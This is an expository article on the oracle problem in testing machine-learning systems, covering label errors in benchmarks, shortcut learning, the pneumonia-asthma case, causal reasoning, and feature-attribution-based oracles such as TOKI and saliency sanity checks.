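# Explanations and causal models as test oracles for machine-learning systems

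## What a test oracle is, and why learned models lack one

To test software, someone runs it on a chosen input, and then a person or another program decides whether the result is acceptable. Software engineers call the procedure for deciding this a test oracle, a term William Howden introduced in 1978. An oracle for a sorting routine is easy to write, because it only has to check that the output contains the same items as the input and that they are in order. It is much harder to write one for a machine-learning system, which learns its behaviour from examples, because often nobody can say what the correct output for a new input would be. Engineers call this difficulty the oracle problem.

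Some researchers hope to ease the lack of a test oracle with explanations and causal models. An explanation here is an account of how a trained model reached an output. A causal model describes what causes what, either in the part of the world the trained model deals with or inside the trained model itself. These researchers hope that a tester who compares the trained model's reasons with a trusted reference will catch faults that checking its answers would miss.

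### Missed faults and false alarms

Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define a test oracle as a partial function D from test activities to true or false. A test activity is a record of what the tester did to the system and what the tester then observed. The observations can include running time or power consumption as well as outputs. "Partial" means that D may have no verdict at all for some activities, like an oracle for a square-root routine that can only check perfect squares. As a standard for judging D, they posit a ground-truth oracle G, which has a verdict for everything and is always right. Outside trivial cases nobody has G. It serves to define two properties:

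- D is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a) for every activity a that it judges. Whatever D passes really is correct, so D misses no fault.
- D is complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a). Everything correct passes, so D raises no false alarm.

Either property is easy to achieve alone, since an oracle that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. In general no oracle has both, and testers make do with partly correct ones. Writers on bug-finding tools often call a tool "sound" when all its alarms are real, which Barr and colleagues call completeness. The terms "missed faults" and "false alarms" are safer because they avoid this confusion.

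A formal specification, where one exists, can serve as the oracle. Some faults, such as crashes, can be recognized without a specification. A tester checking a new version of a program can compare its output with the old version's, assuming the old version was right. When none of these methods works, a person has to judge the output.

### Programs that nobody can check

Elaine Weyuker used the term "non-testable" for programs "written in order to determine the answer in the first place". For example, nobody would need a program to count the primes below a very large number if they already knew the count.

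Davis and Weyuker's remedy was the pseudo-oracle, a second program written independently by other people to do the same job. A second team counts the primes by a different method, and the tester compares the totals. If the totals differ, at least one program is wrong, but the tester can't tell which from the comparison. If they agree, the tester has some evidence that both are right. The strength of that evidence depends on how independent the teams were, because both could have made the same mistake, such as counting 1 as a prime.

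A metamorphic relation doesn't require a second program. It is a rule about how outputs should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a given way. Barr and colleagues use the exponential function, for which eᵃ · e⁻ᵃ = 1. A tester who doesn't know the value of e to the power 0.3 can still run the program on 0.3 and −0.3 and multiply the results. A correct program returns about 1.350 and 0.741, and their product is 1 up to rounding. Any other product exposes a fault. A product of 1 proves little, because a program that computes powers of another positive number, such as 2, instead of e passes the same check for every input.

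Both devices have counterparts in machine learning. Seca (2021), in *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning*, lists 21 metamorphic relations from the literature, among them reordering the attributes, renaming the classes, or adding an attribute with the same value for every example, and then retraining. Seca also reports a distinction between relations that are necessary properties of the algorithm and relations that a user only expects to hold. A violation of the first kind means the code has a bug, while a violation of the second means the algorithm does not behave as the user expects. The tester needs knowledge from outside the program to write down such an expectation.

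For machine-learning systems, the pseudo-oracle takes the form of differential testing, in which the tester trains several models, or runs one model on several software platforms, and looks for disagreement. Liem and Panichella, whose work Seca reviews, measured how much the predictions of differently trained models varied on each image. High variation often indicated an ambiguous image or a bad label. A disagreement may therefore come from a model, the software it runs on or the data, and a person still has to find out which.

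### Labels as an oracle

The oracle for a learned model is usually a set of labelled examples that the developers kept out of training. The tester runs the model on each example, compares the output with the label, and reports the share that match. Seca states that in machine learning the data is the oracle. This oracle covers only a small fraction of possible inputs. ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that has long been the standard benchmark for image classifiers, has a validation set of 50,000 pictures. The oracle is undefined for every other photograph, so the tester has to extrapolate from those results.

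ImageNet's labels are often wrong even for the pictures they cover. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained annotators relabel the validation set. About 12% of the original labels were incorrect. A third of the images showed objects from several classes, although the original scheme allows only one label per image, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. One photograph labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge. Typically, an image's label came from the search query that found it, regardless of what the image showed. With the new labels, the accuracy of multimodal language models rises by 5 to 6%, and that of classifiers trained on ImageNet by at most 1.2%. Some of the gain comes from more lenient scoring, since any of several valid labels now counts. The rest comes from false alarms, where correct answers had been marked wrong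 because the old labels were incorrect.

False alarms are concentrated among the hard cases that testers look for. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, identified the 1,892 validation images that 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet all got wrong. Of the images on which new annotators had reached a decision, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% in the whole set. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object in which no classifier could name anything present, and a hard test should consist of such pictures. A bug report compiled from these failures would mostly list labelling errors. The new labels are not ground truth either, since ImageNet's two independent human relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images.

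The opposite error, a wrong output that passes, is harder to see, because a model trained on bad labels learns to reproduce them. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audits a benchmark of scanned documents. Seven annotators worked for about two years and found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8% of the test pages. An automatic method, which flags labels to which a trained model assigns low probability, put the error rate at 2.0 to 6.0% and caught between a tenth and a quarter of the wrong labels. When the mistakes all run in one direction, the model learns the mistaken convention and predicts it with high confidence, so its wrong output matches the wrong label and the test passes. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used the same automatic method, with people checking what it flagged, to estimate that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average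 across ten well-known test sets. The true rate may be considerably higher, because the method can miss many wrong labels.

Tests of language models have the same problem. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traced wrong answer keys to several sources, including mistakes carried over from older question sets and questions with no single best answer. For coding tasks, a test suite takes the place of the label, and it can also miss faults. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes how EvalPlus, which extends the coding benchmark HumanEval with many generated inputs, found programs that the original tests had wrongly accepted.

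### Shortcuts that pass the test

Even if every label in a test set is correct, a model can pass the test by solving the wrong problem. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to tell them apart only by location.

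Geirhos and colleagues call a rule a shortcut if it works on test data drawn from the same source as the training data but fails elsewhere. At least three rules fit the star-and-moon pictures, based on shape, position or the number of white pixels, and no test set from the same source can separate them. A tester can build a test that varies position, but must first suspect position and decide that shape is what should count. The pictures don't determine which feature should count, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended rule depends on the observer.

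Medical images contain many shortcuts. One network trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token that staff placed in the picture, and used the rate of pneumonia there in its predictions. Chest drains cause a similar problem. Doctors insert them to treat a collapsed lung, so a drain in the image predicts the diagnosis very well but doesn't help diagnose untreated patients. According to *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026), larger models trained on more data do not remove the problem, because a classifier can exploit any feature its image encoder can pick up, even one unrelated to the disease.

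A model can even score well on an image benchmark without the images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading 2025 models the questions from six image benchmarks but left out the images. On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of the accuracy they had with the images. The researchers then trained a small text-only model on the questions of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat every leading model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Many of these benchmark questions may have been answerable from their wording alone. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) used a stricter test of 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Without the images, most models still scored well above the 20% expected from guessing. GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it usually refused to answer.

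### The pneumonia case

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example of a fault that correct labels could not reveal. In a mid-1990s project, several institutions wanted to know whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals would then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Home treatment costs less and is safer for low-risk patients, because hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems.

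Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. The usual measure of accuracy is the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as higher risk than a randomly chosen one who survived. On one dataset, the network's AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method. On another, with 14,199 patients, the network's AUC was higher by about 0.02. The network was therefore the best choice when judged against the recorded deaths, which were the only oracle available.

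The project was also trying out a system that learned readable rules. It was less accurate, and one of its rules was that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls showing the doctors this rule at the next project meeting. They considered asthma a serious risk factor, but after some thought they said the pattern was probably real. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early. Hospitals usually admitted them at once, often straight to intensive care, and treated them aggressively. This treatment lowered their risk of death below that of other pneumonia patients.

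The labels were true, and the rule described them correctly. Using the rule improved a model's test score because the test patients came from the same hospitals and had received the same care. But if the model had been used as intended, it might have recommended sending asthmatic patients home, without the care that had kept them alive.

The fault was exposed because the rule was readable and the people reading it knew what asthma does to someone with pneumonia. Nobody found the rule in the neural network. The researchers presumed that the network had learned it too, and it probably had, since the logistic regression had, but nobody knows how the network would have treated asthmatic patients. They could have patched the network, for example by retraining it without those patients, but they decided against using it because of what else it might have learned. Pregnant women, for instance, may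 also have received prompt care and come out as low-risk. The researchers had no way to check for such errors, so the project went ahead with logistic regression, in which a person can find the weight on asthma and change it.

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues found some basis for this worry when they fitted a newer kind of readable model to the same 14,199 patients, with an AUC of 0.857. The model reproduced the asthma pattern. It also assigned lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease and to those with a history of chest pain, two patterns the rule learner had not found. The researchers suspected the same cause but had no proof, and they recommended investigating it.

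Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting deaths and costs should use the asthma pattern, because it is accurate under present care, but a hospital deciding whom to admit should not. The same output for the same patient is correct for one purpose and faulty for the other, so an oracle can't judge it by a label attached to the patient. A good score after deployment doesn't show that the output was right for its purpose either. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) shows mathematically how a model that guides treatment can leave patients worse off and still look accurate afterwards, because the change in treatment brings about the predicted outcome.

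### Seeing, doing and imagining

The hospital's records contained the answer to a different question from the one the hospital had. *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference with Reflections on Machine Learning* (Pearl, 2018) sorts such questions into three levels. Association is about what we can infer from one observation about another. Intervention is about what would happen if somebody changed something, and counterfactuals are about what would have happened in a particular case if things had gone differently.

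A causal graph, whose arrows show which variables may directly affect which others, helps to distinguish them. For the pneumonia patients, three arrows are enough: from asthma to intensive care, from asthma to death, and from intensive care to death. The following numbers are invented and assume that chance alone decides who receives intensive care within each group.

| | Receive intensive care | Die with it | Die without it | Die overall |
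|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 95% | 5% | 30% | 6.25% |
| No asthma | 20% | 4% | 12% | 10.4% |

At the level of association, P(death | asthma) is 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 30% = 6.25%, well below the 10.4% for everyone else. A model trained on these records would correctly learn that asthma goes with survival. An intervention, which Pearl writes with the word "do", sets a variable from outside. If the hospital sends everybody home, care no longer depends on asthma, so the arrow from asthma to care disappears from the graph. P(death | do(no intensive care), asthma) is 30%, against 12% for the others, so the patients with asthma now have the higher risk.

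That calculation depends on the assumption about chance. If doctors had chosen the sickest asthmatic patients for intensive care, the few they left out would have been healthier than average, and 30% would be too low. Pearl points out that the data can't be used to test the assumption in a graph like this one, where arrows link every pair of variables. It has to come from someone who knows how the hospital works.

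Counterfactual questions, such as whether an asthmatic patient who survived in intensive care would have died at home, require still more. Suppose that 95 of 100 such patients survive in intensive care and that 30 of the 100 would die at home. Then between 25 and 30 of the 95 survivors (26 to 32%) would have died at home, depending on how many of the 5 who die in intensive care would also have died at home. Even a perfect experiment that measured both death rates could not narrow this range. Narrowing it requires a structural causal model, which adds to the graph an equation for each variable and a probability distribution over the background factors that the graph leaves out. One can then hold a patient's background factors fixed, change the treatment, and compute the outcome.

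In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) proved that, for almost all structural causal models, data from one level of the hierarchy leave questions at higher levels undecided. Held-out records belong to the level of association, but the decision to admit a patient is an intervention. The asthma rule would therefore still have passed a test on more records of the same kind, however many were added.

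### Candidates for the missing reference

If labels cannot show that a model is right for the wrong reasons, the tester needs something that bears on the reasons. Researchers have tried several things:

- Feature attributions give each part of an input a score for how much it contributed to the output. For one pneumonia patient, the entry for asthma might come out as lowering the predicted risk.
- Transparent models are models that a person can read in full, such as a list of rules. A tester can use one in place of the opaque model or next to it, as a second opinion. The rule learner in the pneumonia project ended up in that role by accident.
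- A causal model of the world describes the domain, for instance how asthma, treatment and death depend on each other. A tester can derive from it how outputs ought to respond to a change in the input.
- A causal model of the network describes the steps by which the trained network computes its output. Researchers check it by changing the network's internal values and watching what happens to the output.
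- Explanations in words include the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer, and descriptions that another model produces from a network's internal activity.

Any of these can describe the model incorrectly. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached its output, and plausible if a person finds it reasonable. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model that never received an X-ray, yet its explanations of chest X-rays were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

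Even a perfectly faithful explanation shows only what the model did. The asthma rule was completely clear, but an engineer who knew nothing about asthma could have read it without noticing a problem. Recognizing the rule as evidence of a fault required outside knowledge, and for the insurer it was not a fault. Of the five candidates, only the causal model of the world directly describes patients and treatments. A transparent model trained on hospital records describes those records, including whatever is misleading in them. A description of the network's inner workings becomes a standard of correctness only when the tester has a known, correct procedure to compare it with.

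*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) explicitly separates observation from judgement. It studies classifiers that detect a collapsed lung and may rely on the chest drain. For the observation, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into many separate features. They kept the 120 of 12,288 features that best separated X-rays with a collapsed lung from those without. They then asked a language model to score how spurious each feature was, without telling it which images contained a drain. The judgement that a drain is no evidence of a collapsed lung came from the language model's general knowledge of medicine. If that knowledge had been wrong, the features would have looked just as clear, and the researchers would have steered the classifier away from evidence it ought to use.

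## Checking a model's reasons with feature attributions

A feature attribution for a text classifier usually scores each word by its contribution to the output. If a classifier calls a book review negative mainly because of the word "boring", a tester has little reason to object, but if "through" has the highest score, the tester may suspect that the classifier is using a shortcut.

*A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) recounts a well-known case in which a random forest (a model that combines the votes of many decision trees) sorted newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 92.4% accuracy on the test set. A person reading the attribution scores found that the model was exploiting a quirk of the dataset that made the task much easier than it would be elsewhere. Software engineers have since tried to automate this check, so that a program passes or fails each prediction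 based on the reasons behind it.

### How the scores are computed

The simplest method is word omission. *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018) defines the score of a word w in a text x as p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without w), the drop in the probability of the predicted class ŷ when w is deleted. Because this method deletes one word at a time, it can give low scores to words with similar meanings. If a review contains both "dull" and "boring", deleting either one may change the probability little because the other is still there.

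Gradient methods leave the input intact and compute how fast the output would change if the numbers representing a word changed very slightly. This is quick, but it requires access to the model's internals.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, needs only the model's outputs. It makes many copies of the text, often thousands, with random words missing, and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear model that predicts the outputs from which words are present, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. Each word's coefficient is its score.

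SHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. For a text of M words, the score of word j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every selection S of the other words, where |S| is the number of words in S and v(S) is the model's output when only those words are present. It equals the average change in the output when word j is added, taken over every possible order of adding the words.

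SHAP and word omission can disagree about whether a word counted for or against a positive verdict. Suppose a classifier gives a probability of "positive" of 0.5 for an empty text, 0.9 for "good" alone, 0.4 for "not" alone and 0.2 for the invented review "not good". Adding "good" to the empty text raises the probability by 0.4, but adding it after "not" lowers it by 0.2, so its SHAP score is the average, +0.1. The score of "not" is the average of −0.1 and −0.7, which is −0.4. The two scores sum to −0.3, the change in probability from the empty text to the full review. Word omission gives "good" a score of 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2. Both calculations are right, but word omission measures only the effect of removing "good" from the full review, while SHAP averages the word's effect over both orders of adding the words.

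Each extra word doubles the number of selections, so practical tools estimate SHAP scores. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes several methods, including KernelSHAP, which uses a weighted linear regression much like LIME's.

### TOKI, an automatic oracle for text classifiers

*Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers* (Tung, Cho and colleagues, 2024) presents TOKI, an oracle built on such scores. It defines a prediction as trustworthy if it is correct and the reasoning behind it is plausible. TOKI looks for implausible reasoning only in correct predictions, since comparing predictions with their labels already reveals the wrong ones.

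Their opening example is a classifier of Amazon reviews that correctly classified one review as negative with high confidence. According to LIME, the most important words were "back", "the", "anything" and "through". When the researchers removed some of these words, the prediction changed to positive, although the text still contained "too slow" and "give up". When they inserted "back", "through" and "anything" into a positive review, the prediction changed to negative. Replacing words with synonyms had not changed the original prediction, so an ordinary robustness test would have found nothing wrong.

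TOKI first compiles a list of keywords for each class:

1. It runs an attribution method on the training texts that the classifier gets right.
2. For each class, it pools the words that contributed most and averages their scores.
3. It turns the words into embeddings, lists of numbers that place words with related meanings close together, and groups neighbouring words into clusters.
4. It keeps the clusters whose average embedding is close enough to that of the class name. Their words become the keywords.

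The clusters capture indirect relations. For example, "extension" is not obviously related to "computer", but it is close to "file", which is. TOKI sets the threshold for closeness using about 32,000 pairs of synonyms and as many random pairs, choosing the value that best balances the errors in separating the two groups. Six embedding methods vote on each word, to limit the effect of any one method's bias. The candidates for the list all come from the model under test, which affects how far the list can be trusted.

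To judge a new prediction, TOKI finds the nearest word in the pool for each word in the explanation. If that neighbour is a keyword, the word counts as related and r(w) = 1. Otherwise r(w) = 0. With sᵢ as the score of word wᵢ, the prediction passes if

Σ sᵢ r(wᵢ) ≥ Σ sᵢ (1 − r(wᵢ))

Suppose a classifier correctly calls a review negative. The related words are "slow" (0.19), "boring" (0.15) and "disappointing" (0.08), which total 0.42. The unrelated words are "back" (0.21), "through" (0.17) and "anything" (0.13), which total 0.51. The prediction fails the test, even though it is correct, because the related words have the lower total. A single word can change the result. If the embeddings had placed "anything" next to a keyword, the totals would have been 0.55 and 0.38, and the prediction would have passed. The rule is also lenient, because a model can draw almost half of the total score from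 irrelevant words and still pass.

### Results on 8,086 predictions

The researchers assembled a benchmark of 8,086 correct predictions, of which 1,154 are labelled "untrustworthy". It has five parts: movie reviews and newsgroup posts from Nguyen's study, mental-health posts from CAMS, hate-speech data from *HateXplain* (2020), reports from software issue trackers, and a new set that the researchers labelled themselves. They compared TOKI with a baseline that fails every prediction when the classifier's confidence is below 0.9.

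Specificity in the table is the share of untrustworthy predictions that the oracle caught. The geometric mean, or G-mean, is the square root of the product of specificity and the share of trustworthy predictions that passed. TOKI's figures are for LIME explanations.

| Part | Untrustworthy | TOKI accuracy | TOKI specificity | TOKI G-mean | Confidence accuracy | Confidence specificity | Confidence G-mean |
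|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews and newsgroups | 47 of 358 | 0.930 | 0.638 | 0.789 | 0.771 | 0.340 | 0.533 |
| Mental health | 739 of 1,945 | 0.878 | 0.775 | 0.854 | 0.615 | 0.732 | 0.631 |
| Hate speech | 304 of 3,306 | 0.933 | 0.661 | 0.797 | 0.640 | 0.605 | 0.624 |
| Software issues | 45 of 2,232 | 0.958 | 0.689 | 0.815 | 0.944 | 0.200 | 0.438 |
| New set | 19 of 245 | 0.922 | 0.737 | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.105 | 0.312 |

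The paper reports a G-mean of 0.312 for the baseline on software issues, but its own formula gives 0.438. The abstract reports that TOKI's accuracy is 142% higher than the baseline's, but the advantage in the accuracy columns ranges from about 1% to 46%.

Accuracy is a poor measure here because most of the predictions are trustworthy. An oracle that passed every prediction would be 98.0% accurate on the software issues, beating TOKI, and 92.2% accurate on the new set, tying with it. Specificity and G-mean are more informative, and TOKI beats the baseline on both in all five parts. A model's confidence is a weak indicator of whether its reasons are sound. Among predictions with a confidence of at least 0.8, between 2% and 29% were untrustworthy, depending on the dataset.

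TOKI still misses about 305 of the 1,154 untrustworthy predictions, roughly a quarter. False alarms are a problem where faults are rare. On the software issues, the rates in the table imply about 31 real alarms and 81 false ones, so almost three in four alarms would be false. The researchers also tuned both TOKI's clustering threshold and the baseline's cut-off on the benchmark itself, so these results may make TOKI look slightly better than it is.

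TOKI's performance depends heavily on the attribution method. On the reviews and newsgroup posts, it catches 64% of untrustworthy predictions with LIME and 39% with word omission or gradients. On hate speech, its G-mean is 0.797 with LIME, 0.697 with omission and 0.550 with gradients. The gradient results may be unreliable, because the accuracy printed for hate speech is 0.684 but the other figures in that row imply about 0.42. LIME is slow, however, because the researchers used 5,000 altered copies of each text. Labelling the 3,306 hate-speech predictions took more than five days on a laptop with LIME and less than an hour and a half with word omission.

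TOKI needs the keywords. *Automated Trustworthiness Testing for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2024) describes an earlier tool from the same research group that compared each important word directly with the class name. In the benchmark, a version of TOKI that works this way passed only about 1% of the trustworthy predictions on hate speech and software issues. Few of the words that signal a bug report, for example, resemble the word "bug".

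### Attacks as indirect evidence

The researchers also used TOKI's word lists to attack classifiers. An attack makes small changes to a text, meant to preserve its meaning, until the classifier's prediction changes. Their method replaces keywords with similar keywords that had low average scores, and replaces unrelated words with similar words that had high scores for another class. They compared it with A2T, an existing attack that chooses synonyms by meaning alone.

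The guided attack succeeded more often than A2T on ten of eleven datasets and equally often on the other. On Amazon reviews, the success rates were 36.2% and 18.7%, while on the newsgroup posts they differed by only 0.2 percentage points. The guided attack also changed fewer words on average, for example 7.5 instead of 9.8 on one set of film reviews.

So the averaged attributions do contain information about how the classifiers behave, which is some evidence that they are faithful, and this evidence doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the explanations. But it is weak evidence for TOKI's verdicts, because the researchers attacked random samples of texts and did not compare predictions that TOKI had passed with predictions it had failed. Some successful attacks also don't involve a shortcut. In one, replacing "banal" with "insipid" changed the classifier's prediction from negative to positive.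 A classifier could make that mistake because it had rarely seen "insipid".

### What the labels measure

The benchmark doesn't establish that TOKI is a good detector of shortcuts, because its labels don't record which predictions used one. The labels record something else, which differs between the benchmark's parts.

- For the reviews and newsgroup posts, Nguyen showed crowdworkers a text with the supposedly important words highlighted, and asked them to guess the classifier's output and rate their confidence. TOKI's developers labelled a prediction untrustworthy if workers guessed wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence.
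- For mental health and hate speech, they compared the ten highest-scoring words with the words that annotators had marked as the reason for the label. A prediction counts as trustworthy if at least half of the ten are among the marked words.
- For software issues, researchers had rated LIME's explanations in *Studying the explanations for the automated prediction of bug and non-bug issues* (2022). The labels use two of their criteria: whether the words were related to the prediction, and whether they were unambiguous.
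- For the new set, three trained annotators looked at the prediction with its LIME explanation and judged whether it was trustworthy.

All of these are judgements of plausibility, and they assume that the attribution is faithful, which it may not be. If a classifier relies on a shortcut but LIME attributes the prediction to "awful", the annotators approve, TOKI passes the prediction, and the benchmark counts this as a success because the label and the oracle share the same error. TOKI's developers list faithfulness among the threats to their results and respond by trying three attribution methods, but the labels still contain no independent evidence of what the classifiers used.

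People can't supply that evidence by looking at explanations. *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (2022) reports Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that human judgement should have no part in evaluating faithfulness, because faithfulness concerns the model and not what people expect of it. Nguyen likewise points out that a faithful explanation of a weak classifier need not match human intuition. In Nguyen's study, the crowdworkers' results correlated only moderately with automatic measures based on deleting words. Other factors also influenced the workers' results; a worker can often guess the verdict on a film review just by reading it.

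The human annotators whose marked words serve as the reference also disagree with one another. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement of 0.49 among HateXplain's annotators about which words matter, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In a Portuguese dataset with two expert annotators, it was 0.62. Researchers usually keep only the words that a majority marked, which hides this disagreement. The rule of half can also fail a prediction for reasons unrelated to the model. If annotators marked only four words in a post, at most four of the ten highest-scoring words can match, so the rule labels the prediction untrustworthy whatever the classifier did.

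Muscato and colleagues also measured plausibility and faithfulness separately, using the attention weights of several hate-speech classifiers as explanations. The classifier whose highlighted words overlapped most with the annotators' had an overlap score of 0.557, and deleting its highlighted words reduced its confidence by 0.380. Another classifier had an overlap score of 0.141, but its confidence fell by 0.479. An oracle that used plausibility as the pass criterion would have ranked the first classifier higher, although its explanations were less faithful.

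A word can be related and actually influence the prediction but still be the wrong reason for it. Nguyen quotes a review that calls Steve Martin one of the funniest men alive and then complains that this film has none of his hilarious moments. The classifier relied on "funniest" and "hilarious" and wrongly classified the review as positive. On a favourable review, counting cheerful words regardless of context would give the right answer, and TOKI would pass it.

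### Code, tables and images

*UntrustVul* (Tung, Du and colleagues, 2025), by some of TOKI's developers, applies the idea to programs that look for security holes in source code. It describes a detector that correctly flagged a function with nearly 100% confidence. The faulty line received 8% of the attribution, while two lines in a different branch of the code received 45% between them. A programmer who trusted those scores might repair the wrong lines.

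UntrustVul compares the highlighted lines with patterns from past vulnerabilities. It marks a line as irrelevant if the line resembles no known vulnerable line and does not affect, through data or control flow, any line that does. The standard for relevance comes from recorded faults, not from the detector's own attributions. On about 115,000 predictions by four detectors, UntrustVul separated trustworthy from untrustworthy predictions with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.88. Its F1 score, which combines missed faults and false alarms, was 82 to 94%. However, on most of the datasets about nine in ten predictions counted as untrustworthy, so flagging every prediction there would score about 95%.

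That high share partly reflects a strict rule. The researchers divided the number of lines that were both highlighted and vulnerable by the number that were either, and required a score above 0.5. A detector that highlights the one vulnerable line and two others scores a third and fails. The researchers state that they test plausibility and rely on the explanation method for faithfulness.

In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) tried to include faithfulness when judging explanations of predictions on tabular data. Their system, REX, withholds a prediction when its explanation looks poor. It learns from SHAP scores, automatic measures of their faithfulness and stability, and human ratings. In simulations on five datasets, lists of relevant and irrelevant features replaced the human raters. For the two medical datasets, the lists came from clinical guidelines.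 An explanation counted as good only if it was faithful, stable and plausible, and REX separated good explanations from poor ones with an AUC of 0.67 to 0.99.

The task was harder with real people. Participants rated 1,050 explanations from a model that estimates the chance of a football shot becoming a goal. REX predicted their ratings with an AUC of 0.64, while the model's confidence did no better than chance (0.46). The researchers had already removed explanations on which the raters disagreed strongly. The ratings also reflect football fans' beliefs about what should affect a shot, which may not match what does.

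Feature attribution is also harder for language models that classify table rows, because one feature, such as "Age: 50", spans several of the word fragments they process. *TabSHAP* (2026) handles this by removing the whole feature and measuring how far the model's probabilities for all classes shift. This distance has no sign, so it isn't enough on its own to tell whether a feature pushed a decision the wrong way.

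Language models look most suspect on the direction of a feature's effect, meaning whether the feature raises or lowers the prediction. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) compared the SHAP scores of language models on financial data with those of LightGBM, a standard method based on decision trees. The two sets of scores agreed on direction only 50 to 60% of the time, barely more than chance. The comparison uses LightGBM as a kind of pseudo-oracle for reasons, so disagreement alone doesn't show which model is wrong.

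For images, the attribution is a map of the regions that mattered. *Saliency-R1* (2026) trains a vision-language model by rewarding it when its map aligns with the right part of the picture. Good alignment is weaker evidence once a model has been trained for it, so a test that doesn't depend on the maps is useful. In the paper's follow-up test, the researchers added noise to the pictures. The trained model lost more accuracy than the original when the noise covered the foreground, and less when it covered the background.

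In *A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2025) replaced the human judge with a vision-language model. Their system blacks out everything except the regions that the attribution map marks as important, and the vision-language model scores from 0 to 5 how well the visible part supports the classifier's answer. A right answer with a low score is the counterpart of a TOKI failure. In the main comparison, the automatic scores correlated with human scores at 0.50 to 0.54, while human scores correlated with each other at 0.71.

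The same researchers also tested their system on faults that they had put into models on purpose. They trained 31 models to tell cats from dogs, some on normal pictures and some on pictures in which every cat picture had a red dot at the top right. For each model they took 20 pictures and counted the wrong answers and low scores. The models trained with the dot tended to have more of them, with a correlation of 0.70 in absolute value. The researchers knew which models were faulty without consulting any explanation, which TOKI's benchmark doesn't allow. But a tester can't work out from a correlation how many of the faulty models the system would have caught, and a red dot in a fixed corner is an easy shortcut to recognise on a map.

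## How often attributions miss or misreport faults

Researchers can test an attribution method by putting a defect into a model on purpose and checking whether the scores reveal it. Such a defect is called a planted fault, and the red dot on the cat pictures was one. Because the researchers already know what the fault is, they can compare the scores with what is really in the model, not with what people find reasonable.

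### Maps that ignore the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested a minimal requirement for attribution maps. If a map describes what a network has learned, erasing that learning should change the map. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input. After each step, they recomputed the maps for the same images and compared them with the originals.

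Maps made from plain gradients changed when parts of the network were made random, but those from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while tracing the output back through the network, stayed the same however much of it was random. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one. Its maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had become random, so someone who only looked at the maps could have missed the damage, even though the correlation between the old and new scores, with their signs included, fell to zero almost at once.

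The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised their training pictures and did no better than chance on new ones, yet Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. An edge detector, which uses neither a model nor training data, produces similar maps, and an outline of the object looks plausible whether or not the network used the object.

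Researchers still run the randomisation check, but its result can depend on how they measure similarity. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) applied it to a vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as a series of patches. It compared the maps before and after randomisation using cosine similarity, a common measure that is 1 for maps with identical proportions. The similarity was 0.628 for Integrated Gradients and 0.963 for the model's own built-in map, which suggests that the built-in map hardly depends on what the model learned. But the built-in map's most important tenth of patches overlapped with the original tenth by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the check only as a complement to other tests, because of published criticism of randomising from the top layer down.

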